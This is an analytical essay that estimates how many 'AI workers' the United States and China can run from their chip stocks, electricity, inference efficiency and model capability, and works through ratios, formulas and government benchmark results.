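An invented example shows how one set of chips can support nearly all of these answers. Country A has 400,000 older chips, each equal to one H100, and this year it bought 500,000 new chips from its own manufacturers, each equal to 2.5 H100s. Country B has 250,000 older chips, each equal to half an H100, and this year its factories made 50,000 chips, each equal to 0.8 of an H100. Companies from B also rent the equivalent of 110,000 H100s from A.

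| What is counted | Country A | Country B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 900,000 | 300,000 | 3 to 1 |
| H100-equivalents used | 1,540,000 | 275,000 | 5.6 to 1 |
| H100-equivalents owned | 1,650,000 | 165,000 | 10 to 1 |
| H100-equivalents made this year | 1,250,000 | 40,000 | 31 to 1 |

All four ratios are correct, but the second row is the relevant one for AI workers. Supporters of export controls will be tempted to cite the last row to show that the controls work, and opponents to cite the first.

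### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

The highest ratios compare new production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) estimated that the AI chips Huawei makes would have 5 per cent of the total computing power of those Nvidia makes in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's share halves between 2026 and 2027 even though its number of chips doubles, so the total computing power of Nvidia's output has to grow about fourfold if Huawei's chips get no better, and by more if they improve. The forecast for 2027 therefore depends as much on Nvidia meeting its plans as on Huawei's difficulties.

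Epoch AI's later estimate, updated in September 2026, is similar for 2026 (under 4 per cent) and lower after that. Epoch AI attributes this to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. It expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory in 2028 as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and to get 9 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. Multiplying the two puts Huawei's output at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made, its output would rise to only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Access to foreign memory therefore affects the result far more than the other uncertainties in the estimate.

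China has chip manufacturers besides Huawei, and the United States has suppliers besides Nvidia. In ChinaTalk's count, other Chinese manufacturers supplied over a fifth of the domestic computing power. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, nearly as much computing power as ChinaTalk thought Chinese companies could use in total at the end of 2025. Including all American suppliers raises the ratio. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American production in 2026 would equal 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei's between 62,000 and 160,000, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to 1.

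Neither country keeps all of its own production or relies on it entirely. Nvidia sells worldwide, and about two-thirds of the compute in ChinaTalk's count came from foreign suppliers. The production ratio shows how China would fare if it had only its own chips, but it is a poor measure of how many AI workers China can run this year.

Current chip production affects the stock of computing power quite soon because the industry is growing so fast. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year's chips always make up about 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold. The world's stock would grow from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 50 million at the end of 2026, and a year-old ratio between countries' stocks is already out of date. Without imports, smuggling or rentals,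 China's share of the stock would fall quickly towards its much smaller share of production.

### Electricity

Running copies of an AI takes electricity as well as chips. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of the AI chips inside it. OpenAI's figures for the end of 2025 are 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Two years earlier, OpenAI needed nearly 2 kilowatts for each, so better chips also get more computing from a limited power supply.

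Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, estimate from building-by-building records that American data centres of all kinds will have 56 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026 and Chinese ones over 24. Other published figures for China differ by a factor of 15, so the Chinese estimate needs some caution. Still, it suggests that China has enough power for the chips it has. ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the country. Even if each needed three times as much power as one of OpenAI's, together they would use about 6 gigawatts, a quarter of the capacity.

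Everlyn and her colleagues reach the same conclusion by other means. They say China is largely free of power constraints and can finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year, but has many vacant sites and too few chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate from satellite images that Huawei has up to 286 megawatts for AI computing equipment at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The site is one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

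The Carnegie Endowment sees limits on grid capacity, permits and political support tightening in the United States. But CNAS (2026) identified chip production as a binding constraint on the whole buildout for 2026, so electricity looks like the bigger threat to the chips that American companies buy next. If they can't power those chips on time, America's usable stock will grow more slowly than its purchases suggest, and its lead will be smaller than the production figures imply.

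*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's electricity boom could help it narrow the gap in AI. Cheap, plentiful power lets China run less efficient chips, and more of them, but only if it can get them. Comparing the two countries' electricity use is also a poor substitute for comparing their compute. In 2024, American data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours and Chinese ones about 140, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*. The ratio is less than 2 to 1, but these figures include ordinary data centres, and less efficient chips use more electricity for the same work.

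### What to ask of a quoted ratio

- Is it a ratio of chips or of computing power? If it is in computing power, at what precision, and does the unit reflect inference?
- Is it installed stock or one year's production?
- What date does it refer to, and was it a forecast at the time?
- Does a chip count for its owner's country, its location or its user's country?
- Are smuggled chips, rented chips and the smaller Chinese manufacturers in it?
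- Who exactly is on each side: two countries, Nvidia and Huawei, or two laboratories?
- Are the chips installed, powered and working?
- How wide is the range for China, and would the argument still hold at both ends?

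## Turning compute into a number of AI workers

Converting a stock of chips into a number of AI workers requires knowing how much computing a day's work takes. Estimates differ by factors of hundreds. The most fully explained estimate covers only OpenAI in autumn 2025, and its method has held up better than its numbers.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, Epoch AI estimated how many people's work the company's chips could do on tasks that AI could already handle. It began by counting tokens:

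1. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44 per cent of them for inference, which is about 480,000.
2. Those chips could do about 10²⁵ operations a day. Their peak rate is roughly eight times higher, but Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI got only 5 to 30 per cent of the peak.
3. GPT-5 probably used between 50 and 300 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, that is 100 to 600 billion operations per token.
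4. Dividing the daily operations by the operations per token gives somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

As a check, Epoch AI also estimated output from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending around 4 billion messages a day. If a message averages 4,000 tokens, and businesses that connect their own software to the model add a quarter more, GPT-5 was producing about 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion. Because that figure mixes what the chips could produce with what they were actually producing, it may understate capacity.

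Epoch AI first converted tokens into workers using the speed of human thought, which it took to be about 380 words a minute. That comes to roughly 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day, and dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This method assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth the same as a token of human thought. It overstates the number of workers on hard problems, because the model may produce pages of reasoning to reach something a person sees at once. For translation, the estimate is too low, because GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a translator's thinking time would suggest.

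The other conversion uses tests by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems and has timed people on software tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 2.4 to 24 million AI workers. Multiplying by eight assumes that a day-long job is no harder than eight one-hour jobs. That is doubtful, because an agent on a long job has to keep track of more and find more of its own mistakes.

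Epoch AI's combined median estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. The median implies about 2.7 million tokens per workday, a convenient figure for the calculations below. But the top of the interval is about 750 times the bottom, so the 7 million estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

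### Why a count based on the brain is so much lower

Some earlier estimates divided the available compute by the computing power of a human brain. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day, so OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would be enough for little more than 100,000 brains. Counting only eight hours of the brain's day raises the number to about 350,000. Epoch AI calls the 100,000 figure about 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the difference is only about 70 times.

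The two methods give different estimates of how much computing a worker needs. At 300 billion operations per token and 2.7 million tokens per workday, GPT-5 would use about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations for a day's work, around a hundredth of the brain method's estimate. The brain method may count operations that an AI worker doesn't need, because a brain also runs a body and makes sense of what it sees, and GPT-5 debugs programs without doing either. The brain method's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second is also very uncertain.

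The token method is better for estimating the number of AI workers because it starts from tasks that AI systems have done. The brain method makes more sense as a guess about an AI that could do everything a person can, if that AI needed as much computing as a human brain.

### The general formula

Epoch AI's calculation can be written as

AI workers = (compute for inference × utilisation) ÷ (operations per token × tokens per workday).

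Compute for inference is the peak number of operations the chips could do in a day, and utilisation is the fraction they achieve in practice. The denominator is the "compute needed per AI worker" in Heim's argument, split into two parts that analysts can estimate separately. Epoch AI had already applied utilisation to the figure of 10²⁵ operations, so applying it again would count it twice.

The formula counts only work that AI can do. OpenAI could not have filled 7 million jobs in 2025, because most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 could not do, however many tokens it used. With a more capable model, the count applies to more tasks, but it doesn't necessarily rise, and it may fall if the model is larger.

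The formula also converts copies into AI workers. A copy that produces 35 tokens a second around the clock produces about 3 million a day, which is roughly one AI worker if a workday takes 2.7 million tokens. If a workday took 240,000 tokens, the same copy would equal 12 or 13 AI workers.

Two estimates of the AI workforce can differ threefold only because one analyst counted workers at their desks at a given moment and the other counted days of work. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed estimated from the METR tests and the price of renting chips that one H100 does about an hour of expert work in half an hour. The 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024 could then do 8 million hours of work every hour, which Milkweed puts at roughly 1 per cent of the work of a billion human knowledge workers. But chips can run all night, and in 24 hours they would do 192 million hours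 of work, as much as 24 million people working eight hours each.

### Newer figures

OpenAI's compute has grown since. Epoch AI later estimated it at 1.7 million H100-equivalents for December 2025, and press figures suggest that the company split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research. That leaves about 870,000 for inference, 1.8 times the October figure. If everything else stays the same, the median rises from 7 million to about 13 million workers. OpenAI also committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending, so the current number should be considerably higher.

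The number of tokens per workday is harder to update. Milkweed cites a test on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, in which AI agents used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in each eight-hour run. Input tokens are the text a model reads, including its own earlier work, and output tokens are the text it writes. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run almost 70 million such agents a day if only output tokens count, but little more than 1 million if every input token took as much computing as an output token. The actual number is between these estimates, because chips can store and reuse the results of processing earlier text.

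Figures from two large employers are close to the 2.7 million tokens per workday implied by the older estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which would be around 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. These figures don't confirm the older estimate, because they measure how much AI one employee uses, and that employee may be getting anywhere from half an hour's to several days' work out of it.

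01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes 57.6 million output tokens per worker per month, or about 2.9 million per working day. This is again very close to Epoch AI's figure, but the paper estimates only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. One of its methods divides the AI industry's revenue, about $90 billion a year, by the cost of running an AI worker. This measures how much AI work customers are buying, which can be far below what the chips could supply.

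Work does not increase in proportion to tokens, either. Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI companies, reports that a 40-fold rise in compute spending at OpenAI produced about three times the work-hours, and that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Assuming that OpenAI's workforce grew as fast as its compute spending would therefore have greatly overstated its growth.

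### More copies or faster copies

The formula treats utilisation as a single number, but utilisation depends on how fast each copy runs. To produce one token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory. Epoch AI uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The rack can read the model's parameters, about 500 gigabytes, in just under a thousandth of a second. Each read yields one token for every copy the rack is serving, whether that is one copy or hundreds.

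Each additional copy adds arithmetic and some reading, because the chips must also read the stored record of the text that copy is working on. In Epoch AI's simplified model, with requests of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, total output grows until the rack serves about 870 copies. Beyond that point, arithmetic limits output, and more copies only slow the others down. With 25,000 input tokens, the rack reaches that point at about 130 copies.

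The trade-off is large in practice. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports test results that the industry group MLCommons published in November 2026 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system:

| Requests at once | Tokens a second for each | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 32 | 48,929 |
| 5 | 161 | 804 |

Running each copy five times as fast cut the total by a factor of about 60. Five requests is an extreme case, and a company could choose something in between. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates the fastest speed available at each cost per token for several models.

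Faster copies are worth the extra chips when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof, or when there is a deadline, as during an attack on a computer network. For a million unrelated insurance claims, slower copies are better because they process more claims per chip. If a person thinks 240,000 tokens in eight hours, or about 8 tokens a second, the faster copies in the MLCommons test run at nearly 20 times human speed and the slower ones at about 4 times. Running millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, as Amodei describes, takes more chips than running the same number at human speed.

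Counting chips in H100-equivalents can understate their capacity for inference. Nvidia's H200, for example, has the same processor as the H100, and so the same rating, but its larger and faster memory lets it produce tokens up to 1.9 times as fast on one widely used model, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*.

The length of the text matters even more. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens a second the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if all of them had been running a model like Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute. The last column converts the result at 2.7 million tokens per workday:

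| Input tokens per request | Output tokens a second | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 640 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 190 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 16 million |

The bottom rows are becoming more relevant. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents working through many steps on long texts now account for most inference. Its test data also show chips reusing stored results for over 95 per cent of the input. Epoch AI treated each request as new, so 16 million is probably too low for agents. Even so, an estimate of the world's AI workforce that leaves out text length could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

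### From one company to two countries

Much of this uncertainty disappears in a comparison between countries. If a workday could take either 1 million tokens or 10 million, the number of AI workers in each country is uncertain by a factor of ten, but the ratio between the two countries stays the same as long as both need the same number of tokens per workday.

Heim's step from ten times the compute to ten times the workers assumes that there are none. Suppose instead that the smaller country uses 60 per cent of its compute for inference and the larger one 30 per cent, and that the smaller country's models need half as many operations per token:

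| | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Share used for inference | 30% | 60% | 1 to 2 |
| Compute used for inference | 3 | 0.6 | 5 to 1 |
| Operations per token | 1 | 0.5 | 2 to 1 |
| AI workers | 3 | 1.2 | 2.5 to 1 |

Two fairly ordinary differences would cut the lead ratio by three-quarters. The central estimate for the end of 2025 is that the United States leads China by 5 or 6 to 1, and these differences would reduce that to 1.25 or 1.5 to 1.

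The inference share could also move the other way. Training a first-rate model takes a certain amount of compute, whatever the size of the country. If that amount is 0.5 on the scale of the table, and both countries spend that much on training and research, the larger one has 9.5 left for inference and the smaller one 0.5, a ratio of 19 to 1. A country with few chips can therefore either protect its AI workforce by training less, or keep up with the best models and run few copies of them. Heim's analogy of a manufacturer with one excellent product and few production lines describes the second choice.

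The evidence on operations per token is better. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, which takes 64 billion operations, plus extra for long texts. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 was 100 to 600 billion operations, and the two models score about the same on its index of general capability, so Kimi K2.6 plausibly needs half as many operations or fewer. But Kimi K2.6 came out well after GPT-5, and it scores clearly below GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. American companies also offer smaller, cheaper models of their own. Some of the apparent Chinese efficiency comes from choosing to run smaller models, and a fair ratio has to compare AI workers that can do the same tasks.

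The choice of speed can outweigh a tenfold lead in compute. If a country with ten times its rival's compute ran all its copies at the fast setting in the MLCommons test, and the rival ran all of its own at the slow one, the rival would produce about six times as many tokens. Nobody would run a whole country's AI that way, but a country that devotes many of its chips to fast copies will have a smaller lead in numbers than its compute suggests, and will presumably think the speed is worth it.

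### Why cheaper AI may leave the ratio alone

The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. For example, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

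*The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Both rates are much faster than the growth in the number of chips, so more efficient methods have probably done more than new data centres to increase the number of AI workers of a fixed quality.

In the formula, better methods reduce the operations per token or the tokens per workday. If both countries get the same improvement, their AI worker counts rise by the same factor and the ratio between them doesn't change. A 13-fold improvement, for example, would take a country with 10 million AI workers to 130 million and a rival with 1 million to 13 million.

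The ratio changes if the improvement reaches one country later. The price of a given level of performance falls by an average of 47 per cent a quarter. If the country with fewer chips were three months behind, it would need nearly twice the compute for the same work, and a compute ratio of 10 to 1 would become a workforce ratio of about 19 to 1. For performance that companies have only just reached, the price falls by 66 per cent a quarter, and the same delay would make the ratio about 29 to 1. If the country with fewer chips found the improvement first, the ratio would shrink by the same factor. Chinese companies have the stronger reason to look for savings, but they publish many of their models, so American companies can copy what they find.

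Prices are an imperfect guide to the computation used. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium when they first reach a new level of performance and lose it as competitors catch up, which would lower prices without reducing the computation needed. Some of the fall in prices also comes from better chips, which a count in H100-equivalents already at least partly includes. Multiplying the growth in compute by 13 would therefore overstate the growth in AI workers.

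The fall in cost applies to a fixed level of performance, and companies rarely stay at one. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running frontier models has risen each year, even as older levels of performance became cheap. If a country moves its AI workers to the best available model each year, their number may grow slowly or even fall, though each can do more.

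## Judging whether better AI workers outweigh more of them

A count of AI workers doesn't measure how good they are. In his RAND commentary, Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025 and saw the American advantage in the number of AI workers, while Anthropic ranks the models' intelligence first. Which matters more depends on the task. A country can make up for weaker models on some tasks by running more copies, but on others no realistic number of copies is enough.

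### When more copies make up for weaker ones

The simplest case is a job whose parts don't depend on each other, such as sorting a million old patents by subject. If a model can sort a patent well enough, twice as many copies will finish in half the time, and a more capable model adds little.

Extra copies can also help with a single hard problem, provided that a right answer is cheap to recognise. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

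1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success in 22 attempts. A model that succeeds half the time needs four attempts to reach that chance, so the weaker model needs five or six times as many. If the weaker model succeeded only 1 per cent of the time, it would need about 230. Repeated attempts suit formal mathematical proofs, which a program can check line by line, and a lot of programming, where tests show whether the code works.

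Independence is a strong assumption, since copies of one model share the same training and tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose a model always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 10 per cent, and making 22 attempts at each problem doesn't raise the share it solves. An average test score doesn't distinguish this model from one that has a 10 per cent chance of solving each problem.

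Without a checker, 22 attempts that each have a 10 per cent chance of being right produce about two right answers and 20 wrong ones, with no way to tell them apart. Taking the most common answer works only if the right one comes up more often than any particular wrong one. On a yes-or-no question that each copy gets right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 independent copies is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each copy is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is nearly always wrong.

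Most real checkers are somewhere in between. A checker might pass every right answer but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 95 per cent of the answers that pass are right. At a 10 per cent success rate that falls to 69 per cent, and at 1 per cent to 17 per cent. A country with weaker models therefore needs better checking as well as more copies, and if people do the checking, their time may run out before the compute does.

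### When one mistake spoils the result

The economist Michael Kremer described the opposite case in his 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, making a product takes many tasks, and failure in any one can ruin the product. The workers' reliabilities are therefore multiplied together, and a firm cannot replace one very reliable worker with several careless ones.

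An AI agent that does each step of a long job correctly 99 per cent of the time has about a 61 per cent chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. At 95 per cent per step, the chance falls to about 8 per cent.

| Steps in the job | Success at 99% per step | Success at 95% per step | Runs the weaker model needs for each run of the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 8 |
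| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 62 |
| 200 | 13% | 0.004% | 3,800 |

The last column assumes that someone can recognise a successful run and that starting again takes little time or money. Even then, ten times as many copies would compensate for the weaker model at 50 steps but not at 100.

Companies face this trade-off within a single model too. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) describes how Chinese companies save compute through quantisation, or storing a model's parameters as less precise numbers. Chan also notes that some research has found that extreme quantisation makes the model worse. Suppose that quantisation doubled the number of copies but cut reliability from 99 to 98 per cent per step. A company would then complete more 50-step jobs than before, but fewer jobs longer than about 68 steps.

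Real agents, though, run tests, reread their work and try again after a mistake. If the 95 per cent model detects four in five of its mistakes and redoes those steps, it gets about 99 per cent of its steps right, and its chance of finishing a 50-step job rises from 8 to 59 per cent. The repeated steps add only about 4 per cent to the work, not counting the work of checking. If the 99 per cent model is equally good at detecting mistakes, its chance rises from 61 to 90 per cent, so the weaker model would need only one and a half times as many runs as the stronger one, instead of eight times as many.

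This is a strong reply to the O-ring argument, but it depends on the weaker model being good at finding its own mistakes. If it detects only half of them, it finishes the task 27 per cent of the time. Some mistakes also can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file or setting off an alarm.

### How far Chinese models are behind

The United States did better in 2025 than Heim forecast. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, the best Chinese models of late 2025 scored about 145. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 that April, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November. Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

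A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Many of the strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

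The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, performed about as well as GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results had put the model level with American releases only two months old. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, to be similar to the six-month-old GPT-5.2.

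The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. These are the percentages that CAISI measured, with two Chinese models on the left and two American ones on the right:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 74 | 75 | 81 | 90 |
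| PortBench (rewriting software, private) | 44 | 42 | 78 | 80 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 | 39 | 71 | 66 |

The mathematics problems are now too easy to separate the models, but the two software tests are more revealing. Companies can train on the public one or tune their models for it. CAISI built the other, PortBench, and has not published it, and the American models do nearly twice as well on it. Tuning for public tests can't fully explain the wider gap on PortBench, because the gap is just as wide on the hacking puzzles, which are also public.

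CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls, so it has an interest in the results. However, it chose the tests for its DeepSeek evaluation before it had the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check it was running the model properly.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, made the American lead look much smaller. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, while costing 40 per cent less. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought it could narrow the lead within "weeks". But Arena votes mostly reflect how much people like single answers, so they are weak evidence of how well a model handles long jobs.

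A week after the release, the British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable models completed it in six and seven. If all the steps were equally hard, the averages would imply that Kimi K3 completed each step about 96 per cent of the time and the American models just over 99 per cent, much like the invented example above.

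At a 10 per cent success rate, 22 copies of Kimi K3 would probably complete the attack at least once. But that rate comes from one success in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, whereas a real company might shut out later copies after catching an early one.

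Another part of the assessment suggests that having more AI workers can't always make up for their being less capable. Models had to turn 41 known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. The best American models got as far as running their own code on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. If Kimi K3 lacks some skill that this requires, running more copies of it will not help.

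Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It came fourth on the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 55 points, three behind the best American model, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came second on the same company's hacking index, so the Chinese weakness in hacking may be shrinking. Chinese models still lag on Epoch AI's index. Replying to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 162 on that index, a level that an American model, GPT-5.5 Pro, first exceeded exactly six months earlier.

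Other estimates are close to this. The blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the original Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, and most likely six. According to The Decoder, the British institute thought open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. State of AI reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded the gap had effectively closed. About six months seems the best overall estimate for late 2026, but the gap is smaller on short questions and probably larger on long jobs.

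The gap may widen again. Citing unnamed sources, the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its November date for releasing its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.4 instead, and says its new design lets it match models about three or four times its size. If that is true, China's AI workers will need less compute even though the flagship is late.

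### What a completed task costs

A fair comparison has to include what each model costs to run. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was neither much worse on public tests nor much more expensive per token. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of the seven tests CAISI could compare, with results ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had found that DeepSeek's earlier models cost more than American ones and performed worse.

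So a country whose best model is eight months behind doesn't necessarily spend more compute on the tasks it can do. Prices are only indirect evidence of compute, though, and CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the cost of failures. Including them gives

cost per completed task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate.

On Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3 cost $0.95 per task at its highest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol $1.04 and Claude Fable 5 $2.75. Those prices cover every attempt, including failures. If checking the results is free, Kimi K3 costs less per success than Fable 5 wherever its success rate is at least 35 per cent of Fable 5's. If Kimi K3 completed a task 10 per cent of the time and Fable 5 completed it 60 per cent of the time, a success would cost $9.50 from Kimi K3 and about $4.60 from Fable 5. In the network attack, where each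 attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, Kimi K3 used as many as a billion tokens per success, compared with roughly 150 million for the best American models.

The length of a model's reasoning also affects the comparison. The Kimi K3 benchmark results that thezvi discusses all come from its maximum setting, at which it typically used many more tokens than American models on similar tests. Part of its score therefore came from using more tokens, and a country that ran Kimi K3 this way could run fewer copies with the same chips.

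CAISI's ratings allow a rough version of the same calculation for two countries. It rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 13 times as high. Suppose that country A has a model as good as GPT-5.5 and six times the compute of country B, whose model is as good as DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each of A's attempts takes twice as much compute, A makes 300 attempts for every 100 of B's. With free checking, the results depend on how hard the tasks are:

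| B's success rate | A's success rate | Tasks A completes | Tasks B completes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 297 | 90 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 50% | 93% | 279 | 50 | 5.6 to 1 |
| 10% | 59% | 177 | 10 | 18 to 1 |
| 1% | 12% | 35 | 1 | 35 to 1 |

The same chips can give a lead anywhere from 3 to 1 to 35 to 1. If checking an attempt takes resources, the lead on hard tasks grows, because B has to check many more failures for each success. For example, if a check takes five times the resources of one of B's attempts, the 18 to 1 lead in the third row becomes about 30 to 1.

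The top row understates what A can do, because A would not use its best model on easy tasks. With a small model about as good and as cheap to run as B's, A would complete six times as many tasks as B. GPT-5.4 mini appears to roughly fit that description. So Heim's step from the compute ratio to the workforce ratio looks about right for ordinary tasks, at least with the models of April 2026, but it gives too low a workforce ratio for hard tasks.

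Which row matters most depends on where AI creates the most value. The Chinese industry analyst Xiang Ligang expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to last for some time, but thinks China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI affordable (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for human-level AI and mainly want to bring AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. These policymakers are betting that the upper rows matter most, while Anthropic is betting on the lower ones.

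If Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, the lower rows also hold only for a limited time, and the head start matters most where being first has lasting effects. In software security, for example, Anthropic says that the developers of the Firefox browser, who had early access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A rival who gets an equally good model six months later can't exploit the bugs they have already fixed. The same delay matters much less for a translation or an insurance claim.

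### When the better models also have more chips

The United States currently has both more AI workers and better ones, and these advantages multiply. In the third row of the table, A's lead of 18 to 1 comes from making three times as many attempts and succeeding nearly six times as often. If B's model became as good as A's without costing more to run, the lead would fall to 3 to 1. The American advantage on hard tasks is therefore larger than a count of AI workers suggests, but supporters of the workforce argument can't attribute all of it to numbers, because much of it would disappear if China's models became as good.

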